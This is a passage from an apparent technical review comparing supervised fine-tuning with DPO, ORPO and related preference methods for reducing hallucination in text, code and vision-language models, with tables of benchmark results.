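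This explains the rise in confidence better than the loss of accuracy, because dropping hedges alone would not change the model's answers. The length penalty may also have removed text that helped the model reach the right answer, but the experiment does not test that. Accuracy on MMLU did not change, which suggests that the model had not lost knowledge in general. The reward model was also one of the newer ones that Fein and colleagues describe as overcorrected for length, so the penalty may have targeted a bias that its developers had already reduced.

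A standard test of the reward model can miss such failures. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score based only on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a real fix from a bias that has moved elsewhere, because the trained model will write different answers. They recommend measuring length, confidence and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) in the trained model's own answers, along with correctness. None of the 30 published works they surveyed on reducing reward biases reported enough of this evidence to confirm a fix, and none measured how confident the trained model's answers were.

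## Which does more when the answer must follow a supplied document or code?

When the prompt contains a report, search results or the surrounding lines of a program, a model doesn't need to have memorized the facts. This changes what counts as a bad training answer. A claim in a biography is risky if the base model cannot recall it, but a claim in a summary is risky if the document does not support it, even if the claim is true, because it teaches the model to answer from memory instead of from the document. Developers can also check answers more easily, because they can compare them with the supplied text instead of searching the web or questioning the base model.

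Cleaning the supervised data and training on preferences have both produced large gains on these tasks. Two studies that directly compared SFT and DPO found opposite results.

### What InstructGPT showed

InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 family of assistants, is often cited as a case where preference training did worse than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how GPT-3 models of three sizes were fine-tuned on about 13,000 prompts, then trained with reinforcement learning based on human rankings. Labellers also marked invented content on closed-domain tasks, such as summarization, where the output should contain only information from the input. The rates below come from OpenAI's January 2022 announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*.

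| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented content on closed-domain tasks (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

The citation is accurate. Reinforcement learning more than doubled the rate of invented content, and the paper's own figure for InstructGPT is even higher, at 21%. But the table's rates combine all three model sizes, so they can't show whether the effect held only for the largest model, as one reader of Goldberg's post claimed.

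The result reflects these particular preferences more than preference training in general. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first when collecting training labels, but asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Only 8.7% of the prompts used for the rankings asked for summaries, answers from a given text or extraction. Another 56.8% asked for open-ended generation or brainstorming, where users often want the model to invent things. Training on this mix probably did little to make the reward model penalize added details. On TruthfulQA, which supplies no document, the same training doubled the score.

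### Removing training answers that ignore their source

ClimateGPT 7B, an open model for climate questions, receives retrieved passages before it answers, but they supported only 30% of its claims. In *Listen to the Context*, Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues (2025) traced much of the problem to the model's supervised training data. They used GPT-4o to split the training answers into claims and check each claim against the text supplied with the question.

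| Training examples | Number | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| Senior experts, passages attached | 74 | 93% |
| Experts, passages attached | 403 | 52% |
| Non-experts, source text in the prompt | 1,160 | 90% |
| Non-experts, source text in the prompt, irrelevant passages added | 1,024 | 91% |
| Non-experts, open question, passages attached later | 2,368 | 43% |

The answers in the last row may have been true. Their writers had given only the web addresses of their sources, and a simple rule later picked one passage from those pages. The model was therefore trained on many answers whose content was missing from the passages paired with them. The experts had attached passages only for their most important claims.

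Thulke and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning on different parts of the data and tested each model on 334 open-ended prompts:

| Training data | Claims supported by the retrieved passages |
|---|---|
| Everything | 30% |
| Without the examples that had passages attached | 57% |
| Also without the open questions | 58% |
| Also without the source-in-prompt tasks, open questions kept | 49% |
| General instructions only | 53% |

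The examples with attached passages made up only about 4% of the data, but removing them nearly doubled the share of supported claims. The source-in-prompt tasks helped by 5 to 8 points, even though their text was supplied in the prompt and not through retrieval. The removal was crude because it also discarded about a thousand examples with well-supported answers. Thulke and colleagues suggest finding better passages for the poor examples instead of throwing them away.

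The gain came from the new model making better use of the passages it was given, not from shorter answers or more knowledge of the climate. The average number of claims per answer fell only from 21.1 to 19.2, while the number of supported claims rose from about 6 to 11. When the models answered without passages, a collection of climate documents supported 59% of the original model's claims and 57% of the new model's. With passages, those shares were 61% and 69%.

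The improvement also appeared on questions about climate policy, where support rose from 44% to 58%. It appeared with a different automatic checker too. However, Thulke and colleagues only spot-checked their main measure and did no systematic human evaluation. Their improved model also still scored below Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which reached 67% when instructed to rely on the passages.

A smaller study, *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization* (2023), supports the same remedy. It filtered the training summaries with a model that predicts whether one text implies another. In a manual check of 50 generated summaries, 4 contained hallucinations, compared with 18 without the filter. The automatic scores showed no clear improvement, so a developer who relied on them might have discarded a useful method.

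### Ranking summaries with two weak metrics

For preference training on documents, a developer needs to know which of two answers follows the source more closely, and automatic metrics often get this wrong. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) had the model being trained write pairs of summaries, then scored them with two metrics that take little compute. One metric measures similarity in meaning between the summary and the source, and the other estimates whether the source implies the summary. They kept only the pairs on which both metrics agreed and used DPO to train the model to prefer the higher-scoring summary.

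They scored one-sentence summaries of news articles and Reddit posts with AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well the source supports the summary, which was not used to label the preference pairs. The DPO columns show the better result from two methods of making those pairs.

| Model | News, start | News, DPO | Reddit, start | Reddit, human-preference RL | Reddit, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
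| BART (0.4B) | 61.9 | 86.6 | 84.9 | 73.1 | 94.2 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 59.7 | 75.8 | 89.6 | 81.5 | 93.8 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 86.1 | 88.7 | 91.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled (7B) | 82.5 | 83.2 | 89.1 | – | 90.9 |

Reinforcement learning on overall human preferences lowered the scores of all three models tested, much as it had increased confabulation in InstructGPT. DPO on preference pairs chosen for factual consistency raised all three scores.

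The labels mattered enormously. An earlier method, model-based preference optimization, always prefers the summary produced by beam search, which keeps several likely continuations in play as it writes. Such summaries are more accurate on average, but not in every pair. Ye and colleagues compared the two labelling rules on BART, which started at 61.9 on news:

| Summary paired with the best beam-search summary | Similarity of the pair | Beam search always preferred | Both metrics agree |
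|---|---|---|---|
| Second-best from beam search | 0.94 | 62.0 | 86.6 |
| Most likely word at each step | 0.83 | 36.3 | 86.1 |
| Random sample | 0.35 | 66.4 | 72.0 |

In the middle row, the labelling rule made a difference of about 50 points. With good labels, pairs of similar summaries worked better than pairs of dissimilar ones, perhaps because the similar summaries differed in little besides their facts. The agreement filter discarded 27% to 37% of the pairs, and its effect was less consistent. Compared with using both metrics without the filter, it improved 11 of 16 runs and slightly hurt the other five.

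These experiments do not show that DPO beats good supervised data. BART and GPT-J had learned from human reference summaries, some of which probably contained unsupported details, and the starting versions of Llama and DeepSeek had no such training. Ye and colleagues did not run SFT on the preferred summaries, so their results can't separate the benefit of the rejected summaries from the benefit of better examples.

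Some of the gain may also come from leaving out details. A GPT-4o-mini judge preferred the DPO summaries to those of the starting models in only 39% to 51% of comparisons, and its explanations favored summaries with more detail.

### SFT and DPO on medical questions

*MedTrust-RAG* (Ning, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT and DPO on multiple-choice medical questions with retrieved documents. The trained model, called the verifier, either writes reasoning with citations or declares the evidence insufficient, in which case the system searches again, up to three times. Another model then uses the verified reasoning to choose an answer.

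GPT-4 wrote the preferred reasoning, and Ning and colleagues kept it if it led a separate, frozen model to the correct answer. They also kept GPT-4's statements that the evidence was insufficient. Most of the rejected responses came from Qwen3-4B, a smaller model. The rejected responses showed four kinds of error: reasoning the documents did not support, reasoning that left out what was needed to answer, unnecessary refusals, and citations of the wrong documents. The full set had over 17,000 examples. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, with averages calculated for the untrained verifier.

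| Training of the verifier | Llama 3.1 8B: MedMCQA | MedQA | MMLU-Med | Llama average | Qwen3-8B average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 58.5 | 68.1 | 60.6 | 70.0 |
| SFT | 54.7 | 63.1 | 69.0 | 62.3 | 71.3 |
| DPO | 57.5 | 62.3 | 72.4 | 64.1 | 72.6 |

DPO raised accuracy about twice as much as SFT on average, but its lead was under 2 points, and SFT did better on MedQA with Llama. Accuracy is also a weak measure of grounding here, because a model can pick the right option from memory, and the system answers from memory when all its searches fail.

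Ning and colleagues therefore measured the four errors directly. DPO had lower rates than SFT for most errors and datasets. With DPO, unsupported reasoning on MedQA fell from 57.9% to 43.0%, and unnecessary refusals on MedMCQA fell from 63.3% to 49.1%. Wrong citations were rare with every kind of training. The size of DPO's advantage is uncertain, because the rejected examples had targeted these same errors and the entailment model that helped select those examples was also used to measure the results.

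The preferred answers came from GPT-4, which had more information than the medical model being trained. A similar mismatch made biographies much less accurate in the FLAME pilot. But the medical model was also given documents during testing, so it could learn to use evidence like that available to GPT-4.

### SFT, DPO and ORPO on missing code

In code completion, the supplied evidence is the program before and after a gap. A model hallucinates if, for example, it fills the gap with a call to a function that does not exist. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* tested three losses on the same 100,000 pairs of completions. Each pair contained the developer's real code, which was preferred, and a rejected version in which a GPT model had altered a detail, such as a method name, argument, variable or import.

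ORPO, which Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced in 2024, adds a preference term to the SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l)}\right)\right], \qquad \mathrm{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)}$$

Here $P(y)$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in $y$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the preference term. ORPO needs no reference model.

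Suppose training lowers $P$ from 0.8 to 0.5 for the preferred completion and from 0.8 to 0.2 for the rejected one. This change lowers the DPO loss. ORPO's preference term also falls, but its SFT loss per token rises from 0.22 to 0.69. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the total ORPO loss rises from 0.29 to 0.72, so ORPO discourages the change.

The study tested two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on Delulu, a set of 1,950 gaps in code written in seven programming languages. It measured exact match, the percentage of completions identical to the developer's code apart from spacing. For the columns marked "cut", the scorer first removed any lines beyond the length of the correct completion.

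| Training | 3B | 3B, cut | 7B | 7B, cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | 52.0 | 42.9 | 48.8 |
| SFT | 58.7 | 59.2 | 61.7 | 61.8 |
| ORPO | 59.7 | 59.9 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| DPO | 13.3 | 16.9 | 24.2 | 25.8 |

SFT and ORPO were within a point of each other, so the rejected completions added very little. DPO ended far below the untrained model.

Writing past the end of the gap explains only a small part of DPO's failure, though the study gives it as the cause. In the study's own scores, cutting the extra lines recovered only 3.6 points on the smaller model and 1.6 on the larger, while DPO trailed SFT by 45 and 38 points. Cutting did raise the larger DPO model's text similarity to the developer's code from 0.36 to 0.62, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the untrained model reached 0.77 after the same cut, so DPO had also made the remaining code less like the developer's.

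The DPO loss may explain this result. Suppose the developer wrote `client.get_user(id)` and the rejected version is `client.fetch_user(id)`. Both begin with `client.`, so the probability of that opening cancels out of the loss. The model can become less likely to produce the opening without any penalty, even though an exact match requires it. Both completions also end at the same point, and DPO makes stopping there more likely after one and less likely after the other. Because the two are so similar, these effects may largely cancel. SFT trains the opening and the stopping point in every example. The study did not test this explanation.

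The collapse is also limited evidence against DPO. Exact match gives no credit for a different completion that works, so the scores do not count hallucinations. On three small sets of Python problems, the 3B DPO model did slightly or clearly better than the SFT model. SFT can also fail in this setup. The 7B model scored 18.7 with 5,000 examples and 26.9 with 20,000, both well below its starting point, before reaching 61.7 with 50,000. DPO might have done better with different settings or more data.

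### Why the two comparisons disagree

In the medical study, the verifier could phrase its reasoning in many ways, as long as the next model chose the right option. In the code study, one extra or altered token makes a correct answer fail. DPO moves probability away from a rejected answer without specifying exactly what should replace it, which is much safer when many answers are acceptable. The summary results fit this explanation. Ye and colleagues also used nearly identical pairs and DPO without an SFT term, but AlignScore allows any wording that the source supports.

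Where the rejected answers came from probably mattered too. A smaller model had made most of the medical errors while attempting the task, and the model being trained had generated the rejected summaries. In the code study, a stronger model inserted the errors deliberately, which risks the squeezing described earlier.

Several methods try to produce rejected answers that are plausible but unfaithful. *SCOPE* (2025) fine-tunes a model on half of the data, then mixes its predictions with those of the pretrained model to generate answers with unsupported details. It mixes the two because text from the pretrained model alone would be too easy to reject, and the fine-tuned model alone would make too few errors. *RAC* (2026), which trains models to ask clarifying questions about a search, similarly uses a second model that sees the user's query but not the documents. *Generate, Discriminate, Evolve*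 (2025) samples six candidate sentences and keeps at most two as rejected examples, judging them by how much the evidence helps the model predict them. This filter improved faithfulness and correctness.

Planted errors can still help to choose supervised examples. In the code study, a panel of three models judged whether each altered completion was correct. SFT on 5,000 examples whose alterations fooled most of the panel gave an exact match of 37.7, compared with 32.7 for examples with obvious alterations. Both runs scored below the untrained model. The main SFT run did not use this filter, so selecting examples by difficulty cannot explain its strong result.

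The SFT term has the most direct evidence, since ORPO succeeded on the same pairs on which DPO failed. That result also shows that planted errors alone are not enough to ruin preference training. But ORPO also drops the reference model and averages over length, so the comparison does not isolate the SFT term, and the medical DPO loss worked without one. An SFT term may matter mainly when the model still has to learn the exact form of the output. The untrained code models often wrote too much, whereas BART and GPT-J had already learned to write summaries before DPO. Running DPO on the code pairs after SFT, and separately with an SFT term added to its loss, would test this.

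## Which does more in models that answer about images, audio and video?

Most recent remedies for confabulation in models that read images use preference training, and several cut the share of answers with invented objects by more than half. Few of these studies compare it with SFT on the same answers. In a 2026 experiment that came close to this comparison, SFT on human-corrected answers worked better than preference training on the same corrections on one benchmark, but not on another. The best results came from using both, with preference pairs drawn mostly from the model's own answers and an extra loss term that rewarded the model for relying on the image. None of the experiments below used audio or video.

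### Why a model names objects that are not there

A vision-language model has a visual encoder, which turns the image into a series of vectors, and a language model, which generates an answer from those vectors and the question. Developers first train the combined model on images paired with text, then fine-tune it on instructions about images. Most experiments in this section use LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023 that was trained on 558,000 image-text pairs and then on 665,000 instruction examples.

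The language model has already learned which things tend to appear together. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a road with no cars on it. When asked whether there is a car on the road, LLaVA answers that one is driving there. They attribute this error to how often "car" and "road" appear together in the language model's training text. Suppose the odds of a car are 9 to 1 based on the text alone, and the image is evidence against a car by 4 to 1. A model that combines the two still puts the odds of a car at 9 to 4, a probability of 69%.

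In *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue that many errors arise because the model gives too little weight to what it has already perceived. In their examples, the model's attention fell on the right part of the image even when its answer was wrong. Enlarging the parts the model attended to raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on questions about text in images from 49.3% to 58.1%. But enlarging part of an image, such as a bus number, also gives the encoder more pixels, so this test can't distinguish poor perception from poor use of what the model perceived.

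Errors also become more common in longer descriptions. Fu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization*, found that LLaVA-1.5 invented more objects as they raised the limit on answer length. They suggest that the model neglects the image as its text grows. Another possibility is that the model names the obvious objects first, leaving only small, doubtful details for the end. That would match GPT-4o's long biographies, where errors increased because the model ran out of reliable facts.

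### How image benchmarks count errors

The standard measure, CHAIR, dates from 2018 and compares the objects in an answer with those in the image. It has two forms, which Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, define as follows:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{mentions of absent objects}}{\text{all object mentions}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{answers that mention an absent object}}{\text{all answers}}$$

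Suppose a photo shows a dog, a ball, a bench and a tree, and a model writes, "A dog chases a ball past a bench while a man watches from a car." The sentence mentions five objects, and two of them, the man and the car, are not in the photo, so $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 2/5, or 40%. For $\text{CHAIR}_s$, the answer counts as one with a hallucination. The model named three of the four objects in the photo, so its coverage is 75%.

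| Benchmark | Task | Scores used here |
|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench | Describe 300 images | $\text{CHAIR}_s$ |
| AMBER (generative part) | Describe 1,004 images | $\text{CHAIR}_i$, $\text{CHAIR}_s$ and coverage |
| MMHal-Bench | Answer 96 questions of eight types | GPT-4's rating from 0 to 6, and the share of answers it judges hallucinated |

Below, "hallucination rate" means $\text{CHAIR}_s$ for the first two benchmarks and the rate judged by GPT-4 for the third. $\text{CHAIR}_s$ depends on how many objects an answer names. If each mention independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, 40% of answers with ten mentions will contain an error, but only 23% of answers with five. Coverage therefore matters, because a model can cut its hallucination rate nearly in half by naming half as many objects.

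### Absent objects and invisible details in supervised data

Supervised data can teach a model to ignore the image if the answer to nearly every question is yes. If the object in question is present in 95% of the training examples, always answering yes is right 95% of the time. LRV-Instruction, a 2023 dataset, addressed this imbalance by adding questions about absent objects. When half of the objects are absent, always answering yes is right only half the time, so the model needs the image to do better. The absent objects also have to be plausible, such as a car on an empty road, because a model can reject a whale in a kitchen from the text alone.

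Wu and colleagues apply a similar idea to preference data. They use an image generator to delete objects from images or replace them with common but wrong ones, and they edit the objects named in the questions. The model then learns to give an answer a higher probability given the original image and question than given the edited versions.

A caption can also contain more detail than the model can detect in the image. In *Less is More* (2024), Yue, Zhang and Jin examined how such captions affect when a model produces the end-of-sequence token that ends its answer. If a caption includes the name on a distant shop, which a person can read but the encoder can't, it trains the model to continue with a detail it has to guess. This is the visual counterpart of a fact that the base model hasn't learned.

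Their remedy works on supervised training and uses no preference pairs. According to scores that *MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) collected from other papers, it lowered LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate from 36.4% to 22.7% on AMBER and from 53.6% to 40.3% on Object HalBench. Coverage on AMBER fell only from 51.0% to 49.1%. On MMHal-Bench, however, the hallucination rate rose from 54% to 59%. Learning when to stop seems to help with open-ended descriptions, but a model that has to answer a specific question can't avoid the error by stopping early.

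### Preference training that ignores the image

LLaVA-RLHF, an early attempt to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to images, hallucinated more than LLaVA-1.5 on AMBER. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, list hallucination rates of 46.6% for LLaVA-RLHF and 34.7% for LLaVA-1.5. The developers of LLaVA-RLHF had also enriched the supervised data before the reinforcement learning, so its score combines the effects of both.

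Wang and colleagues found a possible reason why preference training can fail on images. They trained Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with every image removed. The second model scored about as well on MMHal-Bench as the first, so the first had apparently learned little from the images. This can happen when the preferred answers differ from the rejected ones in length, tone or caution, because the model can tell them apart from the text alone.

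Their method, mDPO, adds a comparison in which only the image changes. Let $m$ be the original image and $m'$ a random crop covering less than a fifth of it. For the preferred answer $y_w$, the extra loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(\log \rho(y_w \mid m) - \log \rho(y_w \mid m')\big)\Big)$$

where $\rho$ is the probability ratio from the DPO loss. The loss falls when training raises the answer's probability more with the full image than with the crop. The wording is identical in both cases, so the model can't reduce this loss by learning a style. mDPO also adds an "anchor", $-\log \sigma(\beta \log \rho(y_w \mid m))$, which discourages training from making the preferred answer less likely.

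| Training of Bunny | MMHal-Bench rating | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Object HalBench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| DPO and image comparison | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
| mDPO (all three) | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |

The image comparison helped more than the anchor, and combining them produced a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains. Using an unrelated image as the worse image, instead of a crop, led to a higher hallucination rate on Object HalBench (40.7%), probably because the mismatch was too easy to spot.

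About half of mDPO's gain over DPO on MMHal-Bench came from questions with a false premise about the image, one of the eight question types. The rating on these rose from 1.50 to 4.17. On questions about attributes such as color, mDPO scored 3.08, below both DPO (3.25) and the untrained model (3.92). Each type has only 12 questions, so the smaller differences mean little, but mDPO did not improve answers to every type of question.

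With LLaVA-1.5, ordinary DPO barely changed the hallucination rate on AMBER (from 34.7% to 34.5%), while mDPO lowered it to 24.5%. The supervised end-of-sequence method, at 22.7%, did much better than DPO on this benchmark and about as well as mDPO. mDPO did better on the other two benchmarks, with rates of 35.7% on Object HalBench and 54% on MMHal-Bench. These results show that changes to supervised training can compete with a preference method designed for images, but they don't settle which approach is better, because the supervised method used different training data.

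### Is the image comparison sound?

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, object that mDPO's image loss does not follow from the theory behind DPO. The prompt-only term in the reward, $\beta \log Z$, cancels in ordinary DPO. But an image is part of the prompt, so with two different images a difference remains:

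$$\beta \log Z(m, x) - \beta \log Z(m', x)$$

mDPO leaves this out. Liu and colleagues' own method, SymMPO, takes two similar images and writes a correct answer for each. It then trains the model to prefer the first answer with the first image and the second answer with the second. Each comparison uses one image, so the extra term cancels.

In practice, the omission does not seem to matter much. *IRIS* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists AMBER hallucination rates of 25.4% for SymMPO and 24.5% for mDPO, both on LLaVA-1.5-7B. SymMPO did much better on Object HalBench, with 20.4% against mDPO's 35.7%. But it also trained on about twice as many examples, with feedback from a different model, so it is unclear from these scores how much the corrected loss contributed.

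*Context Blindness in DPO* (2026), by Ko, Park and colleagues, reports a related weakness, that DPO did not teach models to use an accurate caption supplied with an image. Removing the caption hardly changed the margin by which DPO training favored the correct answer over the hallucinated one. Their method, C²-DPO, adds a loss term that rewards a larger margin when the caption is present.

| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B, Object HalBench | LLaVA-1.5-7B, AMBER | Qwen2-VL-2B, Object HalBench | Qwen2-VL-2B, AMBER |
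|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 35.5% | 16.1% | 35.5% |
| DPO without captions | 27.4% | 25.5% | 6.0% | 39.9% |
| DPO with captions in the prompts | 5.9% | 14.9% | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| C²-DPO | 4.8% | 13.8% | 1.6% | 16.1% |

Adding accurate captions to the training prompts did far more than changing the loss. This is an effect of data composition within preference training, and a comparison of DPO with SFT would miss it if only one of them had the captions. The main experiments never removed the image, so they don't test whether the model ignores it. Ko and colleagues' main results also don't report coverage, so part of these large reductions may come from the model naming fewer objects.

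Zou and colleagues go further than mDPO by comparing three versions of the image, including one with the relevant area enlarged and one with added noise. Their method, OPPO, trains the model to favor the correct answer more strongly as the evidence becomes clearer. It also adds terms that act on individual words and phrases.

| Training | LLaVA-NeXT, AMBER hallucination rate | LLaVA-NeXT, coverage | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, AMBER hallucination rate | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, coverage |
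|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 61.1% | 21.1% | 54.6% |
| DPO | 38.3% | 61.2% | 20.5% | 54.9% |
| mDPO | 28.6% | 57.9% | 20.8% | 54.7% |
| OPPO | 26.4% | 58.0% | 19.2% | 55.8% |

On Qwen2.5-VL, the more recent model, no method gained as much as 2 points, and mDPO did no better than DPO. Most of the field's results depend on LLaVA-1.5, so they may not generalize to other models. Qwen2.5-VL is the stronger model and may have had fewer easy errors left to remove. The training pairs may also have suited it poorly, since many came from a public collection of other models' answers. Zou and colleagues report LLaVA-1.5 results too, but their mDPO figures on AMBER are identical to the ones Wang and colleagues published earlier, so they may not come from a new run on the same data.

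### SFT and preference training on the same corrections

RLHF-V, a dataset from 2023, suits a comparison of the two methods because each example pairs a model's original answer with a version in which human annotators corrected the wrong segments. SFT can use the corrected answer as its target, and preference training can use the original as the rejected one. Li and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with each method on about 5,700 of these examples.

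They also tried pairs made from the model's own answers. The model wrote five answers per prompt, and a score based on the model's own probabilities picked the best and the worst. For each answer, $r_{\text{image}}$ is the average log ratio per token between the current model and its previous version when both see the image. $r_{\text{text}}$ is the same quantity without the image. The score is

$$S = r_{\text{image}} - 0.7\,\max(0,\; r_{\text{text}} - r_{\text{image}})$$

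An answer with $r_{\text{image}} = 0.10$ and $r_{\text{text}} = 0.30$ scores −0.04, because training made it more likely mainly without the image. An answer with respective values of 0.08 and 0.05 scores 0.08, so it ranks higher. No outside model checks the answers.

| Training | Object HalBench hallucination rate | AMBER hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% | 29.8% |
| SFT on corrected answers | 24.0% | 25.5% |
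| Preference training on human-corrected pairs, one round | 31.0% | 25.3% |
| Preference training on human-corrected pairs, two rounds | 27.3% | 20.2% |
| SFT, then human-corrected pairs, two rounds | 17.3% | 19.0% |
| Preference training on the model's own pairs, two rounds | 18.3% | 14.4% |
| SFT, then the model's own pairs, two rounds | 8.6% | 11.3% |

With the same human corrections, SFT did more on Object HalBench than two rounds of preference training. On AMBER, SFT matched one round of preference training but was 5 points worse than two. Neither method is clearly better on this evidence. On Object HalBench, SFT followed by preference training did much better than either alone, so their gains partly add up.

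Preference training had some advantages in this comparison. Each round went through the data twice, and Li and colleagues did not test whether more SFT would have matched it. Their preference loss also included mDPO's image comparison and anchor, which have no counterpart in ordinary SFT. Without those two terms, the full method's final rate on AMBER was 30.7%, worse than the 25.5% of the SFT model it started from. On Object HalBench it was 18.0%, still better than the SFT model's 24.0%. Most of the success on AMBER therefore came from the image comparison rather than from comparing answers.

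The result for the model's own pairs without SFT is hard to interpret. In the first round, the formula compares the current model with the original one. Without SFT, these are the same model, so every answer scores zero and the ranking carries no information. That round still cut the Object HalBench rate from 43.3% to 23.6%. Unless Li and colleagues ranked the answers differently in this run, the gain must have come from something else. It may have come from the image comparison, or from a filter that replaced some of the preferred answers with human-corrected ones. Because of that filter, the pairs were not purely the model's own.

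The starting rates are also lower than the 54.7% and 40.4% that Li and colleagues list for LLaVA-1.5 in their main comparison. The rows above are better evidence than the headline reductions, which use those higher figures as the baseline.

### Does it matter who wrote the preferred answer?

Yu and colleagues tested this more directly. They first trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO on reference answers from existing datasets, each paired with a hallucinated answer from the model. For a second round, the model wrote five new answers to each prompt, and a classifier that saw both the image and the reference answer judged whether each contained a hallucination. The most clearly correct answer became the preferred one and the most clearly hallucinated the rejected one.

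In a second version of this round, they went back to using the reference answers instead of the model's own correct answers, and kept the prompts and rejected answers the same.

| Second round of DPO | Object HalBench hallucination rate | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7% | 50% |
| Reference answers preferred | 24.3% | 48% |
| Model's own correct answers preferred | 13.7% | 34% |
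| Model's own answers, unfiltered prompts | 19.0% | 65% |

The model's own answers worked much better than reference answers. Yu and colleagues argue that this is because DPO only reweights answers the model can already give, so a reference answer it would almost never write stays unlikely. The two kinds of answers may also differ in style and length. Yu and colleagues note that the first round of training on reference answers made responses much longer, and that repeating it led to repetitive text.

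The last row shows the value of checking. The usual procedure dropped prompts for which all five answers were correct or all five were hallucinated. Keeping them nearly doubled the data but made the model worse on both tests, presumably because some preferred answers, although on-policy, now contained errors.

OPA-DPO, a 2025 method, is meant to provide the benefits of outside corrections without this mismatch. It first fine-tunes the model on corrected answers, then starts DPO from the fine-tuned model, so the preferred answers are no longer unlikely. Li and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how much this order helps. Running SFT before two rounds on the human-corrected pairs lowered the final rate by 10 points on Object HalBench but by only about 1 point on AMBER.

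Preferred answers from elsewhere can still work well. Fu and colleagues took most of theirs from ShareGPT4V, a collection of detailed captions by GPT-4V, and got the rejected answers by provoking errors in LLaVA. They hid the parts of the image that the model attended to most, made it continue a caption well past its natural end, or put false information about the image in the question. After DPO on about 22,000 pairs, the hallucination rate on AMBER fell from 35.1% to 15.8%, close to the 13.6% of Yu and colleagues' full method.

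Better-informed preferred answers did harm in the FLAME pilot. Captions are different, probably because the model can also see what a good caption describes. They could still do harm when they include details too small for the model's encoder to pick up.

### Do fewer errors mean fewer objects?

Most preference methods lose some coverage, but far less than they gain in accuracy. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER. The starting scores vary slightly between papers.

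| Method | Hallucination rate, before → after | Coverage, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| mDPO | 34.7% → 24.5% | 51.8% → 52.4% |
| Fu and colleagues | 35.1% → 15.8% | 51.8% → 50.2% |
| Yu and colleagues | 34.7% → 13.6% | 51.6% → 48.6% |
| Compagnoni and colleagues, $\beta = 0.5$ | 35.0% → 18.4% | 51.7% → 48.7% |
| Compagnoni and colleagues, $\beta = 0.2$ | 35.0% → 14.7% | 51.7% → 46.6% |
| OPA-DPO, as listed by Yu and colleagues | 34.7% → 11.4% | 51.6% → 45.5% |
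| Li and colleagues | 40.4% → 11.3% | 50.1% → 51.1% |
| REVERSE, as listed by Compagnoni and colleagues | 35.0% → 10.2% | 51.7% → 26.9% |

REVERSE has the lowest hallucination rate, but it names only about half as many of the objects as before.

Compagnoni and colleagues' two rows show how a developer can trade coverage for fewer hallucinations. Their method samples two answers from the model, uses an object detector to list what is in the image, and marks the answer with the lower $\text{CHAIR}_i$ as preferred. Like a reward for precision alone, this does not reward coverage, so only the constant $\beta$ limits how many objects the model stops mentioning. As they lowered $\beta$, both hallucinations and coverage fell.

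Even at $\beta = 0.2$, the model's answers became more selective as well as shorter. Its $\text{CHAIR}_i$ on AMBER fell from 7.6% to 3.0%, while coverage fell by a tenth. If correct mentions also fell by a tenth, mentions of absent objects fell by about two thirds.

Fu and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they asked for answers of 800 words. The original LLaVA-1.5 covered 54.4% of the objects and their trained model covered 54.7%, while the hallucination rate fell from 45.1% to 21.4%. Because coverage barely changed, the improvement can't come from naming fewer objects. On Bunny, mDPO lowered the hallucination rate from 64.9% to 37.7%, but coverage also fell, from 75.6% to 67.4%, whereas ordinary DPO had kept it at 74.1%.

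Coverage counts objects but not their colors, number or positions, so a model could keep its coverage while its descriptions become vaguer. It also doesn't measure other abilities, and some of these methods made models worse at reading text in images.

### Which comparisons are still missing?

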